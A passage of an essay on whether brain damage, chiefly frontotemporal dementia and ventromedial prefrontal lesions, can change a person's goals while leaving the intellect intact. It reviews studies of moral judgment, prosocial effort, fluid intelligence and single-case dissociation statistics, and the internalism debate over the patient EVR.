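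A third possibility is that the patients have trouble taking intentions into account. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* reports that people with ventromedial damage judge actions mainly by their outcomes. In *Integration of Intention and Outcome for Moral Judgment*, bvFTD patients were more lenient than healthy people about failed attempts to harm, and harsher about accidents. One difference between the two trolley cases is that the plan requires the man on the bridge to die, but not the man on the track. Someone who looked only at outcomes would treat the cases alike, even if he cared about both men as much as anyone does. On this account, the change is more one of understanding than of values.

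The dementia patients' moral judgments also seem to have changed more than those of people with fixed damage. In *Moral processing deficit in behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia*, bvFTD patients endorsed more harmful acts even in low-conflict scenarios, the type that all six of Koenigs's patients rejected. Abandoning a baby for one's own convenience, for example, doesn't serve the general good, so a loss of concern for others explains this result better than a new devotion to saving lives.

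### Working for a stranger

In *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation* (2024), Lockwood, Cutler and colleagues used physical effort and real money instead of hypothetical questions. They tested 25 people with ventromedial damage, 15 with damage elsewhere and 40 healthy people. The groups did not differ in cognitive ability or apathy.

In each round, participants could rest for one credit or squeeze a handle for two to ten credits. Squeezing took 30% to 70% of their maximum grip strength. They earned the credits for themselves in half the rounds and for another participant in the other half. They had briefly met this other participant, whose identity was concealed and who could not repay them.

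The ventromedial patients earned about as much for themselves as the other groups did, but they earned 27% less for the stranger than healthy people did and 24% less than people with damage elsewhere. They chose to work for the stranger less often and squeezed less hard when they did.

The same patients worked normally for their own reward, so general apathy, weakness or confusion about the task can't explain the difference. Weakened control doesn't fit well either, because patients would have to resist the urge to rest whoever benefited. Scheffer, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?*, distinguish between being unable to empathise accurately and lacking the motivation to do so. Lockwood's participants only had to decide whether money for a stranger was worth an effort, which didn't require reading anyone's feelings,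 so the results point towards motivation.

The result also makes it less plausible that patients with this damage come to care more about the general good, because they should then have worked harder for the stranger. These were different patients from Koenigs's six, but their damage was in the same region.

The patients still did some work for the stranger, so they had not stopped caring altogether, but it is less certain what they had lost. Healthy people may work for a stranger because they want the stranger to benefit, or because they would feel embarrassed or guilty if they didn't. In the second case, helping is a means to avoiding guilt, and a patient who no longer feels guilt has lost an instrumental goal.

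Willingness to help also depended on the exact location of the damage. Damage near the midline was associated with less willingness to help, and damage further to the side with more willingness than in patients whose lesions were elsewhere. Both areas are part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, so a group average may conceal patients who have changed in opposite directions.

### Gained values or lost concern

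Loss of concern fits most of the dementia patients better than the other explanations do. They can say that an act is wrong but feel little guilt, and their behaviour changes in many situations where other people could be hurt. Weakened control probably also contributes, especially to the sexual advances and public urination. A stronger desire for sweet food or bright objects explains some of the thefts.

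In *Moral reasoning through the eyes of persons with behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia*, Antoniou, Hausermann and colleagues (2023) asked patients to explain their answers to moral dilemmas. The patients talked mostly about kindness and altruism, and the researchers concluded that the patients' utilitarian answers came from positive emotion and concern for others rather than from emotional detachment, the usual explanation.

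Their study gives good reason not to infer coldness from a single "yes". But patients who still know the moral rules presumably still know which reasons sound good, and people often come up with reasons for their choices afterward. A patient's talk of kindness would be stronger evidence if his family also found him kinder.

The evidence of gained values is better for a minority of patients, including the man who preached sexual freedom to his children, the people with new belief systems and some of the new artists. Religion is a less certain example. *Semantic dementia* reports that religious belief intensifies more often in frontotemporal dementia than in Alzheimer's disease, but these patients may be holding an old commitment more strongly.

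### Whether families see the same person

In *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, Strohminger and Nichols (2015) asked which changes make a patient seem like someone else. They recruited 248 people, mostly patients' spouses, from online support groups for frontotemporal dementia, Alzheimer's disease and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which mainly affects movement. Participants rated how much the patient had changed on a long list of traits and whether he or she was "still the same person underneath".

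On a scale from 1 to 5, the average answer to that last question was 4.2 for ALS, 3.4 for Alzheimer's disease and 3.0 for frontotemporal dementia. The diseases had disrupted daily life to about the same extent, so overall disability doesn't explain the difference. Strohminger and Nichols fitted a statistical model that compared several possible causes at once. A change of one standard deviation in moral traits, such as honesty and compassion, went with a change of 0.73 standard deviations in perceived identity. Loss of language had a much smaller effect (0.15). Memory loss and change in a group of non-moral traits that included intelligence made no measurable difference.

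All the ratings came from the same relatives at the same sitting. A wife who feels abandoned may call her husband both less loyal and less like himself, which would inflate the link. It is also hard to tell whether people who answer such questions mean that the patient is literally someone else or only very different, a problem that *The moral self and moral duties* discusses.

A test of the orthogonality thesis requires comparing a patient with his earlier self. The comparison needs only one brain in which goals changed and intelligence did not, so it doesn't depend on whether he is still the same person.

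### How long intellect stays intact

People with early bvFTD often do fairly well on ordinary tests of memory and even of executive skills, according to Liljegren and colleagues. These patients could therefore fail to qualify for an insanity defence, which traditionally requires that the defendant did not know the act was wrong.

"Fairly well" is generous for some of the groups in these studies. Mendez's patients averaged 24.8 on the Mini-Mental State Examination, compared with 29.6 for healthy people, even though the study admitted only patients who scored above 20. The patients averaged 12 out of 18 on the Frontal Assessment Battery. Patients can also lose social understanding early. *The Role of the Right Hemisphere in Emotional and Behavioral Disorders* describes research in which people with bvFTD had trouble recognising emotions and sarcasm in short films. A patient who misses his wife's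 sarcasm is worse at predicting what she will do, so he has lost some intelligence in Bostrom's sense.

In frontotemporal dementia, a patient's values may change two or three years before anyone tests him, and his family may disagree about when the change began. If he scores badly, nobody can tell whether his reasoning was already failing when his values changed. A good score is more informative because the disease gets worse over time. A patient who reasons well when tested very probably reasoned at least as well when his values changed and he began, for example, to steal. Even with a good score, though, he may have declined from an exceptional level to an average one.

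Doctors can take a patient off a dopamine agonist and see whether the old goals return, but they can't reverse dementia. They also can't wait for the patient's condition to settle, as they can after a stroke, and the new behaviour may not last. *Criminal minds in dementia* reports that criminal behaviour is most frequent before diagnosis and declines afterwards. This may be because families start supervising the patients, or because the patients become too apathetic or confused to offend.

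Brain damage that does not worsen over time can produce some of the same changes, so a gradual general decline is unlikely to explain all of them. People with frontal strokes, like people with bvFTD, have trouble combining intentions and outcomes in moral judgement, according to *Moral Judgment Impairment Can Be Seen With Both Dementia and Stroke*. *Frontal lobe and religiousness* (Viana, Silva and colleagues, 2009) describes an 84-year-old woman who bruised both frontal lobes in a fall. Within two weeks she had become far more religious and was going to a spiritualist centre every day, with no other disturbed behaviour. Her psychotherapist, who had been seeing her for four months before the fall, also noticed the change. But she had mild cognitive impairment, so her intellect was not fully spared.

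Koenigs's patient with an IQ of 143 avoids that problem, because the patient had high intelligence and a severe loss of empathy at the same time, and the brain damage had stopped spreading. But the only record of how much the patient used to care about other people is relatives' memories.

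## How intellect was tested, and what a dissociation proves

In the patients who matter most here, goals changed but test scores stayed normal. Neuropsychologists call this a dissociation, meaning that brain damage or a drug alters one function and leaves another intact. How much a dissociation proves depends on which tests the patient took and how doctors came to notice him. Koenigs's patient with an IQ of 143 clearly kept a great deal of ability, but even someone who scores that high can have a large loss that an IQ test doesn't detect.

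### High IQ and low fluid intelligence

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists call whatever explains this tendency general intelligence, or *g*. Tests of fluid intelligence measure it better than the Wechsler IQ scales, which also test stored knowledge.

Duncan, Burgess and Emslie (1995), in *Fluid intelligence after frontal lobe lesions*, found that frontal patients with superior Wechsler IQs scored 20 to 60 points lower on fluid intelligence. Whether intellect appears spared after frontal damage therefore depends on the test, although many researchers had taken high IQs in such patients as strong evidence that the frontal lobes contribute little to general intelligence. If Koenigs's patient had a similar gap, the fluid score would be between 83 and 123. The patient's normal executive tests and good working memory make the bottom of that range unlikely,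 but only a fluid intelligence test could rule it out.

Duncan and colleagues based their result on a comparison of only three frontal patients with five patients who had damage elsewhere. Tranel, Manzel and Anderson (2008), in *Is the prefrontal cortex important for fluid intelligence?*, studied far more people and found no such loss. They gave 80 patients with prefrontal damage and 80 with damage outside the frontal lobes the Matrix Reasoning subtest, which the publishers of the Wechsler scale had added to measure fluid intelligence better. The two groups scored alike, and so did the subgroup with ventromedial damage and its own comparison group. Tranel and colleagues acknowledge that the subtest may be a poor measure of fluid intelligence and that individuals in either group could have declined from their earlier level.

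Roca, Parr and colleagues, in *Executive function and fluid intelligence after frontal lobe lesions* (2010), compared 44 patients with frontal lesions with healthy people of the same age and estimated earlier IQ, about 110. On the Culture Fair, a fluid intelligence test that uses geometric puzzles, the patients averaged 91 and the healthy group 104. A typical frontal patient therefore seems to lose about 13 points, which is a smaller loss than in the 1995 result but still nearly a standard deviation.

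### Which damage lowers fluid intelligence

Patients with frontal damage differ greatly in how much fluid intelligence they lose. In *Fluid intelligence loss linked to restricted regions of damage within frontal and parietal cortex* (2010), Woolgar, Parr and colleagues examined 80 patients to see whether the exact location of the damage explains this. They predicted that three regions would matter: the rear of the outer surface of the frontal lobes, the upper part of their inner surface, and the middle of the parietal lobes. Healthy people use these regions in many kinds of difficult task, so researchers call them the multiple-demand network. Damage to each region predicted a loss of fluid intelligence, and damage elsewhere did not.

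None of the three regions is the orbitofrontal or ventromedial cortex, so damage there could plausibly change what a person values without affecting how well he solves problems. *Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions* (Smith, Pinasco and colleagues, 2021) provides some direct support. In 32 patients, lower Culture Fair scores went with more damage to the multiple-demand network (a correlation of 0.53), but not with damage to another network that includes the ventromedial cortex. That second network also covers many other regions, though, and the sample was small.

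The location of a lesion is still a poor substitute for a test. Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues reanalysed the same 80 patients in *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence* (2018) and found a correlation of only 0.30 between multiple-demand damage and lost fluid intelligence. The damage therefore accounted for about 9% of the variation between patients. An earlier conference abstract from the group, *Fluid intelligence after brain damage* (2007), mentions that some patients had large losses while others with similar lesions had little or none.

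Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues (2022), in *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence*, dispute that the multiple-demand network has any role in fluid intelligence. They gave 12 matrix puzzles to 227 patients with damage on one side of the brain and to 165 healthy people. Healthy people solved 8.7 on average, patients with left frontal damage 7.7, and patients with right frontal damage 6.5. Patients with damage outside the frontal lobes did about as well as healthy people. Scores did not depend on how much of the network a lesion affected.

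The two groups may disagree partly because they measured damage differently. Woolgar and colleagues used the volume of network tissue a patient had lost. Cipolotti and colleagues used the percentage of the lesion that fell inside the network, so a tiny lesion wholly inside it would score higher than a huge one half inside it. This second measure could easily miss an effect of the amount of damage.

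Their finding about the right frontal lobe is harder to dismiss. In Cipolotti's sample, 43% of patients with right frontal damage scored more than 1.5 standard deviations below the healthy average for fluid intelligence. This is a problem for many of the cases described so far. The schoolteacher and most of Miller's patients whose values changed had right frontal damage, and nearly all of Regard's gourmands had damage towards the front of the right hemisphere. These patients' fluid intelligence most needs testing, but hardly any of the case reports give a score for it.

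### Deficits that fluid intelligence doesn't explain

Patients with frontal lesions also do badly on many executive tests. Roca and colleagues asked whether lower fluid intelligence explains these deficits too. They used a statistical adjustment that, in effect, compares patients with healthy people who have the same Culture Fair score. If a deficit disappears after the adjustment, lower fluid intelligence is enough to explain it.

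| Test | Frontal patients | Healthy people | Significant after adjustment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card sorting: discover a rule, then notice when it changes (errors) | 12.9 | 8.0 | No |
| Verbal fluency: list words beginning with F, A and S | 34 | 42 | No |
| Iowa Gambling Task (good choices minus bad) | −1 | 14 | No |
| Go–no go: tap after one tap, do nothing after two (out of 3) | 2.5 | 2.9 | Yes |
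| Proverbs: explain their meaning (out of 3) | 1.8 | 2.7 | Yes |
| Hayling: end a sentence with an unrelated word (out of 6) | 3.9 | 5.0 | Yes |
| Hotel: divide 15 minutes between five office jobs (seconds away from an even split) | 585 | 319 | Yes |
| Faux pas: notice when someone says something hurtful by mistake (out of 20) | 17.5 | 19.1 | Yes |

At most 21 patients took the last six tests, so a deficit may have remained even where it was no longer significant. The deficit in verbal fluency was still nearly significant after adjustment. *The Influence of Fluid Intelligence, Executive Functions and Premorbid Intelligence on Memory in Frontal Patients* reports that, in a different sample, deficits in fluency and on the Stroop test remained clearly significant. *Fluency and rule breaking behaviour in the frontal cortex* also rejects the idea that fluency tests measure only fluid intelligence.

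The gambling task is harder to use as evidence about goals because scores rose with fluid intelligence (a correlation of 0.51). A low score may mean that the player likes big wins, but some players probably lose because they never work out which decks are bad. Patients whose damage included the lower inner surface of the frontal lobes (the ventromedial region) did not do significantly worse than the rest, though Roca and colleagues suggest that a taste for risk may matter more when that region is damaged on both sides.

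The deficits that remained after the adjustment are more interesting here because dividing time between several jobs, noticing an insult and holding back an obvious reply are closer to ordinary conduct than solving a matrix puzzle. Smith and colleagues also found deficits that fluid intelligence didn't explain, using a shortened Hotel task and questions about everyday situations. Patients got 17% of the questions wrong and healthy people 12%. The lesions of the worst performers were scattered around the brain, and patients who did badly on one lifelike task did not usually do badly on the others. Smith and colleagues suggest that such tasks combine so many abilities that damage almost anywhere can disrupt them.

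So a patient can have a normal IQ and fluid intelligence and still manage his affairs badly. By Bostrom's definition, which includes planning and means-ends reasoning, he has lost some intelligence. But the Hotel task has the same ambiguity as the gambling task. A patient who spends the whole 15 minutes sorting coins may have lost track of the other four jobs, or may not care what the examiner asked him to do.

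### An elderly patient with nearly normal scores

The 75-year-old man with orbitofrontal damage and uncontrolled sexual behaviour took a fuller set of tests than most patients in the case reports. He had five years of schooling and had been a carpenter until a fall in 1966 severely injured his brain. He said he soon recovered his mental abilities. In 2008 he went to doctors about a year of memory trouble, and a scan showed old damage to the underside and inner surface of the right frontal lobe.

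He then told them that in the past year he had begun making sexual advances to younger women whenever he was alone and met one. He felt strong desire and couldn't stop himself, and he had intrusive sexual thoughts at other times. He was religious, did charity work for his parish and was ashamed of what he was doing. He resembles Frankfurt's unwilling addict because he still endorsed his old principles while acting against them.

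His memory, language and reasoning tested normal, and he could copy figures, unlike the schoolteacher. His questionnaire score for impulsiveness was also normal, even though he had just described being unable to control himself. Apart from the gambling task, his only lapses were slight trouble with the Stroop test and some bizarre guesses at quantities.

He scored +6 on the Iowa Gambling Task, which is not low given that the healthy people in Roca's study averaged 14 with a standard deviation of 23. But the total doesn't reflect his failure to learn. His scores for successive blocks of 20 choices were 2, 4, 0, 0 and 0, so he picked good and bad decks equally often for the last 60 cards, whereas healthy players increasingly favour the good ones.

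His doctors reported no IQ, and the battery did not include a test like Hotel or Faux Pas, on which frontal patients do worse than their fluid intelligence would predict. The battery showed that he had no obvious dementia, but it did little to test his ability to plan or to read other people.

The timing is also strange, because the injury was about 40 years old when the behaviour began, and his memory complaints started in the same year. A second illness, perhaps an early dementia, might explain both, with the old injury making him more vulnerable. If so, his intellect may have been starting to decline when he scored well in 2008.

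### How dissociations mislead

In a single dissociation, a patient does badly on task A and normally on task B. A may simply be harder than B, so this pattern does not prove that the two depend on separate processes. For example, frontal patients did about as well as healthy people on the four easiest of Cipolotti's matrix puzzles but fell behind on the harder ones. Their reasoning would have looked intact on a test with only the four easiest puzzles.

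Behaving well in a marriage or a job may be harder than defining words. If so, damage that slightly weakened every mental ability could show first in a person's conduct, and his doctors would report that his values had changed but his intellect was spared.

Ceiling effects make this worse. In one of Roca's short tests, every healthy person scored 3 out of 3 and the patients averaged 2.9. When nearly everyone gets full marks, a patient who used to be far above average can decline a lot before losing a point.

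A double dissociation adds a second patient, who does badly on B and normally on A. Difficulty alone can't explain both patients, because if A is simply harder than B, nobody should pass A and fail B. Woolgar and colleagues (2018) found the equivalent pattern across a group. Damage to the multiple-demand network predicted loss of fluid intelligence but not poor verbal fluency, and damage to the language network predicted poor fluency but not loss of fluid intelligence. The lack of a link between multiple-demand damage and fluency is weaker evidence than it looks, because they first removed from each fluency score the part that fluid intelligence predicts. Doing so would also tend to remove any effect of multiple-demand damage on fluency.

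Recovery can create a dissociation that was not there at first. Regard's gourmand patients largely recovered their spatial memory but kept their new passion for food, so a doctor who examined them late would have seen a much clearer dissociation than one who examined them early. The later dissociation was real, but the injury itself had affected both their spatial memory and their desire for food.

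A lesion may cut the fibres between two healthy regions, so a function can fail even though the tissue responsible for it is intact. This mainly weakens conclusions about anatomy. Doctors can still establish whether a patient's goals changed while his intellect survived, without knowing where in the brain either one resides.

### Rare cases and Goldberg's objection

In *Rise and Fall of Modular Orthodoxy*, Goldberg (1995) argued against using dissociations to divide the mind into modules, self-contained units that each do one job. He argued that clear dissociations are rare, and that researchers look for "interesting cases" and forget how many ordinary patients they passed over to find them. He thought the far more common partial dissociations suggest that functions blend gradually into one another across the cortex.

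Goldberg also questioned the assumption that everyone's mind is organized the same way before the injury. He grew up speaking Russian and moved to the United States as a young adult. When tired, he lost everyday words in English and scientific words in Russian, and he had never learned the names of most flowers and fish in either language. He joked that if he had a stroke, neuropsychologists would report remarkable dissociations that had nothing to do with how the brain works. He compared general brain damage to a flood that covers the valleys and leaves the peaks dry. The abilities that were already strongest survive, which makes them look selectively spared.

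In these studies, a general loss could be mistaken for a selective one. A brilliant man with a weak attachment to his family might suffer a moderate general loss that left him with a respectable IQ but no visible attachment. His doctors would think the damage had affected his values and spared his intellect, even though it had reduced both equally.

Goldberg's complaint about rarity has less force against a claim that something is merely possible. He accepts that one genuine case refutes the view that such a case can't exist, but denies that it tells us how most brains are organised. A single patient whose goals changed while his intellect did not would show that the two can separate, even if a thousand others lost both.

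But rarity also makes it more likely that a published case is a fluke. Suppose 1,000 patients have each lost goals and intellect equally, and a test wrongly finds a difference between the two losses 5% of the time. About 50 patients will seem to show a difference, and roughly 25 of them will seem to have lost mainly their goals. If doctors publish only those 25 cases, readers will see 25 dissociations where none exists.

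Larger studies have their own selection problem. *Cognitive reserve and cognitive performance of patients with focal frontal lesions* excluded 78 patients, 60 of them because they couldn't cope with the tests and so had little or no data. Most of those 60 had very large frontal lesions. Excluding such patients makes frontal damage look less harmful to intellect than it is.

### Testing a single patient

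An invented example shows how the statistics work for a single patient. Suppose researchers give one patient and 20 healthy people an IQ test and a scale that measures attachment to long-held commitments, such as a faith, a marriage or a craft.

| | Healthy average | Standard deviation | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment | 50 | 10 | 25 |
| IQ | 100 | 15 | 104 |

The patient's attachment score is 2.5 standard deviations below average. But 20 people give only a rough estimate of the true average and spread, so treating that figure as exact would make him look more unusual than he is. Rittmo and McIntosh, in *The R package singcar*, explain a correction that Crawford and Howell popularised in 1998. It treats the patient as a sample of one. If his score is *x*, and the *n* healthy people have average *m* and standard deviation *s*, then

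*t* = (*x* − *m*) / (*s* √((*n* + 1)/*n*)).

With *n* = 20, the square root is about 1.025. For attachment,

*t* = (25 − 50) / (10 × 1.025) ≈ −2.44,

and for IQ,

*t* = (104 − 100) / (15 × 1.025) ≈ 0.26.

A little over 1% of healthy people would score lower than he did on attachment, while about 60% would score lower on IQ. These scores meet the traditional standard for a dissociation, which requires one abnormal score and one normal one.

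That standard is too lenient, because two almost equal scores can fall on either side of the line between normal and abnormal. In simulations, *Evaluation of Criteria for Classical Dissociations in Single-Case Studies* found that the standard often diagnosed dissociations in healthy people. Crawford and Garthwaite therefore also required the difference between the scores to be unusual. *Simple dissociations for a higher-powered neuropsychology* argues that only this requirement is logically necessary.

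To test it, we express both scores in standard deviations, −2.5 and 0.27, and take account of the correlation *r* between the two tests in healthy people. If *r* is 0.5,

*t* = (−2.5 − 0.27) / √((2 − 2*r*)(*n* + 1)/*n*) = −2.77 / √1.05 ≈ −2.70.

Fewer than 2% of healthy people would have a gap this large in either direction. Crawford and Garthwaite's version of the test, which also allows for uncertainty in the two standard deviations, gives a slightly smaller value of 2.58. The gap is significant with both versions.

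The result depends heavily on the correlation between the two measures, however. In healthy people, scores on an attachment scale may be unrelated to IQ. If *r* is 0, people with strong attachments often have modest IQs, and vice versa, so a large gap is less surprising. The same patient's *t* is then only −1.91, short of the ±2.09 needed for significance at the usual 5% level.

Even with the higher correlation, the test shows that the patient is unusual but not that he has changed. He may always have had weak attachments, as a few healthy people do. His intellect may also have changed. Suppose he used to be a professor, and the researchers compare him with 20 professors whose IQs average 130. His IQ of 104 is then 1.73 standard deviations below their average. If the other figures stay the same, the *t* for the difference shrinks from −2.70 to about −0.75, and the test no longer finds a dissociation.

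A normal IQ is also weak evidence of no loss because healthy people differ so much from one another. If brain damage took exactly 15 points off every patient's IQ, and doctors counted a score as abnormal only if it was in the bottom 5% of the healthy range, about 74% of the patients would still pass as normal. Recruiting more healthy people for comparison would barely help, because they would vary just as much. McIntosh, in *The problem of power in single-case neuropsychology*, complains that researchers have worried a great deal about false alarms in these tests and much less about misses. A miss is the more dangerous error when the claim is that intellect was spared.

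The attachment score also doesn't show what happened to the patient's goals. Depression, apathy or a real change in what he cares about could lower it, and it doesn't measure what he pursues instead. Rittmo and McIntosh recommend using several tasks for each ability, on more than one occasion, which would help guard against chance results and poor tests. To show a change, researchers would also need scores from before the illness, or at least careful accounts from people who knew him then.

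### Intellect lost and goals kept

In the reverse pattern, a patient's intellect would fail while his goals survived. If such patients exist, goals are not simply more fragile than intellect, and the objection about difficulty is much weaker.

In the dementia research already described, patients with Alzheimer's disease were about as reluctant as healthy people to push the stranger in the footbridge dilemma, and new criminal behaviour was much rarer among them than among patients with bvFTD. Together these results resemble a double dissociation, in which Alzheimer's disease damages memory first and bvFTD damages concern for people first.

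The resemblance comes partly from how doctors tell the two diseases apart. The evidence is also indirect, because an ordinary answer to a dilemma doesn't show that a patient still wants what he used to want, and a confused person may have fewer chances to commit a crime. Relatives of people with Alzheimer's disease did report some change in who the person was, more than relatives of people with ALS did.

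It can also be hard to tell whether a goal has survived. A woman with advanced Alzheimer's disease might get up every afternoon to collect her children from school, although they are in their fifties. She may still care about them as much as ever and have forgotten only that they grew up, or she may equally be following an old routine with little feeling behind it. None of the dementia studies above compared patients' goals with a record from before the illness, so the reverse pattern is plausible but not yet well documented. Lockwood's task, in which people squeeze a handle to earn money for someone else, might be a good way to look for it, because it requires little memory and the recipient could be the patient's own child.

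## Patients who know an act is wrong but are not moved by it: the dispute in moral philosophy

The schoolteacher with the tumour knew that his advances towards his stepdaughter were wrong, and made them anyway. People often do what they believe is wrong, usually because they want something else more. Philosophers disagree about whether someone could sincerely believe that an act is wrong and have no inclination at all to avoid it. Some have looked for an answer in patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex.

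### Internalism and the Humean view

Motivational internalism is the view that anyone who judges an act wrong is, at least normally, moved to some extent not to do it. The motive can be weak, and other motives can outweigh it. A man who thinks he ought to visit his sick aunt, feels a twinge about it and stays at home to watch football is consistent with internalism. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral judgment and motivation*, strong internalists think the connection is necessary, so nobody could make the judgement without some motive to act on it. Externalists think the judgement moves only people who also happen to care about doing right.

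On the Humean view, which Bostrom used in defending his thesis, beliefs and desires are distinct and a belief alone never moves anyone. A man's belief that there is water in the fridge sends him to the kitchen only if he wants a drink. This view is hard to combine with internalism if moral judgements are beliefs, a conflict the philosopher Michael Smith called "the moral problem". The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2012) lists the three claims that produce it, each plausible on its own: moral judgements express beliefs about moral facts, they motivate, and motivation requires a desire, which is distinct from any belief.

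Internalism would limit the goals an intelligent agent could have if intelligence also leads to moral truth:

1. A sufficiently intelligent agent would discover which acts are wrong.
2. Anyone who believes that an act is wrong has some motive not to do it.
3. So a sufficiently intelligent agent would have some motive not to do wrong.

If so, a mind that cared only about counting sand could not be highly intelligent, because any such mind would have at least one other motive, however weak. Some internalists can reject this argument because they think moral judgements express feelings rather than beliefs. On their view, someone who calls cruelty wrong already dislikes it, but someone could be highly intelligent without coming to dislike it.

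Externalists reject the second premise. They often appeal to the amoralist, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* describes as an apparently rational, strong-willed person who seems to make moral judgements but is utterly indifferent to them. Internalists can reply that the amoralist only seems to make moral judgements. An imaginary case can't easily settle this dispute, so a real one would be valuable.

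### The patient EVR

*Impaired social response reversal* (2000) calls the patient EVR probably the best-documented case of changed emotion and behaviour after orbitofrontal damage. The neurologist Antonio Damasio tells his story in *Descartes' Error* (1994) under the name Elliot. EVR was a good husband and father with a successful business career until a tumour the size of a small orange grew beneath his frontal lobes. Surgeons removed it along with the frontal tissue it had damaged, mostly in the ventromedial region and more extensively on the right.

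Afterwards he might spend a whole afternoon deciding whether to sort a client's documents by date or by size. He needed two hours to get ready for work, and some days he did nothing but shave and wash his hair, according to the original case report (quoted in Jasser 2017, *Motivational Internalism and Normativity*). He lost one job after another and began collecting junk. He put all his savings into a business with a disreputable partner, despite his friends' warnings, and went bankrupt. He also divorced twice.

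His IQ was in the superior range, and his memory, language and attention were normal or better. He did well at card sorting, which frontal patients often fail, and made sensible guesses at unfamiliar quantities, unlike the elderly carpenter. Low fluid intelligence accounted for card-sorting failures in Roca's patients, so his success is some evidence that his fluid intelligence was intact, though a direct test would be stronger evidence.

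Jeffrey Saver, working with Damasio, then tested whether EVR had forgotten how people are supposed to behave. They published the results in 1991, and Damasio describes the five tasks in *Descartes' Error*.

| Task | Example | EVR's result |
|---|---|---|
| Think of options | How could someone who has broken a spouse's flower pot prevent an argument? | Normal |
| Consider consequences | A bank teller hands over too much money. What happens next? | Better than the comparison group |
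| Find means to a social goal | How did a newcomer to a neighbourhood come to have many friends? | No deficit |
| Predict what people will do | Which of three cartoons shows the likely outcome of this one? | Normal |
| Justify a moral choice | Should a man steal a drug to save his dying wife? | Between stages 4 and 5 |

The stages in the last row run from avoiding punishment (1) to respect for individual rights and the social contract (5). About 11% of middle-class American men reach stage 5 by age 36, so EVR's score was excellent. Yet at the end of one session, after listing many sensible options, he said, "And after all this, I still wouldn't know what to do!"

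EVR, a patient with ventromedial damage, described the ruin of his life so calmly that Damasio thought he suffered more from hearing about it than EVR did from telling it. After looking at pictures of burning houses and people about to drown, EVR said that things that once stirred strong emotions in him no longer did. Damasio and his colleagues also found that emotionally charged pictures did not produce the usual sweating in patients with this damage. In the Iowa Gambling Task, healthy players start to sweat slightly before they take a card from a bad deck. Patients with ventromedial damage don't, although a sudden loud noise makes them sweat normally.

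### Whether practical reason needs feeling

Damasio concluded that people need feelings to reason well about what to do. On his account, feelings narrow the choice by making some options seem attractive and others dangerous. EVR could think of options and predict their results, but without feelings he could not give them different values. Damasio therefore located the fault late in the process, at the point of choosing.

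Damasio reports the same combination of poor decisions and flat emotion in all twelve patients with similar damage whom his group had studied. This is good evidence that the two go together but weaker evidence that one causes the other, since a single lesion can damage two neighbouring systems. The laboratory tasks may also have been easier than real-life decisions. Damasio admits that they were mostly verbal, that the events in them did not unfold in real time, and that nobody reacted to EVR's answers in a way that gave him a new problem.

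Even if Damasio is right, EVR might have lost either goals or intelligence. He may have lost some of his goals, so that nothing mattered much to him and his options seemed equally unattractive. But he kept starting businesses, so he evidently still wanted something. He may instead have kept his old goals but lost the ability to use them in choosing, which would be a loss of intelligence as Bostrom defines it.

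### Roskies's argument

In 1975 Blumer and Benson described patients whose personality and judgement had deteriorated although standard tests found little or no intellectual loss. They called the condition "pseudopsychopathy", according to Schneider and Koenigs (2017). Most philosophers call it "acquired sociopathy", which makes the patients sound more dangerous than they are. Greene and Haidt (2002) point out that patients like EVR are more likely to hurt themselves than to hurt others.

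Roskies (2003), in *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?*, argued that these patients are "walking counterexamples" to internalism. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If strong internalism is true, nobody can believe that an act is right without being motivated to do it.
2. Patients with ventromedial damage have ordinary moral beliefs. They answer moral questions much as other people do, and they don't seem to be lying.
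3. They are not motivated to act on these beliefs. Their conduct doesn't match what they say, and they lack the bodily reactions that other people have.
4. So strong internalism is false.

An internalist could make a weaker claim, for example that moral beliefs motivate anyone who is rational. Roskies replies that internalism is then too weak to be interesting. This is certainly true if "rational" just means "moved by one's moral beliefs", because nobody could then disagree. A defender of the weaker claim would need to explain what makes a person rational without referring to whether their moral beliefs move them.

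### Whether the moral beliefs are genuine

One reply to the second premise is that the patients' judgements are not genuine moral judgements, because they use moral words in what philosophers call an "inverted commas" sense. A tourist might say that it is "wrong" to wear shoes in a certain temple and mean only that the local people disapprove. *Internalism and the evidence from Psychopathy and "Acquired Sociopaths"* (Kennett and Fine, 2008) is one of the works that raise this possibility.

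In a 2006 paper, Michael Cholbi doubted that the patients had moral beliefs, although he accepted that they reason normally about morality and understand moral concepts, and he did not think they were merely reporting other people's opinions. Roskies (2006) answered each of his points in *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs*.

Cholbi argued that people can reason well about claims they don't believe. A patient might see that if enslaving people is wrong then so is selling them, without believing that either is wrong. Roskies replied that the patient can't work out from this conditional alone whether selling people is wrong. To give the usual answer, the patient must also accept that enslaving people is wrong. Cholbi could say that the patient merely supposes this, but Cholbi would then have to explain how brain damage turned a lifelong belief into a supposition with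 the same content.

Cholbi also argued that conduct can outweigh words as evidence of belief. We judge what animals believe entirely from their behaviour, and these patients don't behave like people who believe what they say. Roskies answered that if Cholbi means that people hold a moral belief only when it moves them, he has assumed internalism instead of defending it. If he means that moral beliefs usually move people, there can be exceptions, and the patients may be among them.

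His most original argument was that the patients are poor at working out what is in other people's minds, and may therefore be wrong about what they themselves believe. Roskies pointed out that they pass the standard test, which requires understanding that another person has a false belief, and have trouble only when they must also judge someone's emotions. She added that a person can know his own belief without being able to attribute it to anyone else, as Fermat presumably did when he first came to believe his last theorem.

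*Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* (2005) found the same kind of emotional deficit in 20 patients with ventromedial damage, who were worse than healthy people at interpreting nonverbal expressions of emotion. Nine patients with damage higher on the outer surface of the frontal lobes did not have this deficit. The ventromedial patients' social knowledge is therefore less intact than EVR's results suggest. But a person can misread others' emotions and still believe that stealing from them is wrong.

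Jasser objects that the usual tests ask what other people should do, and nobody has established that the patients think "I ought to do this". This is a reasonable objection to most of the tasks, but EVR's doctors did ask him whether he would steal if he needed cash and was almost certain not to get caught. He answered much as the doctors would have. However, he was only imagining the theft and might have judged differently with the money in front of him.

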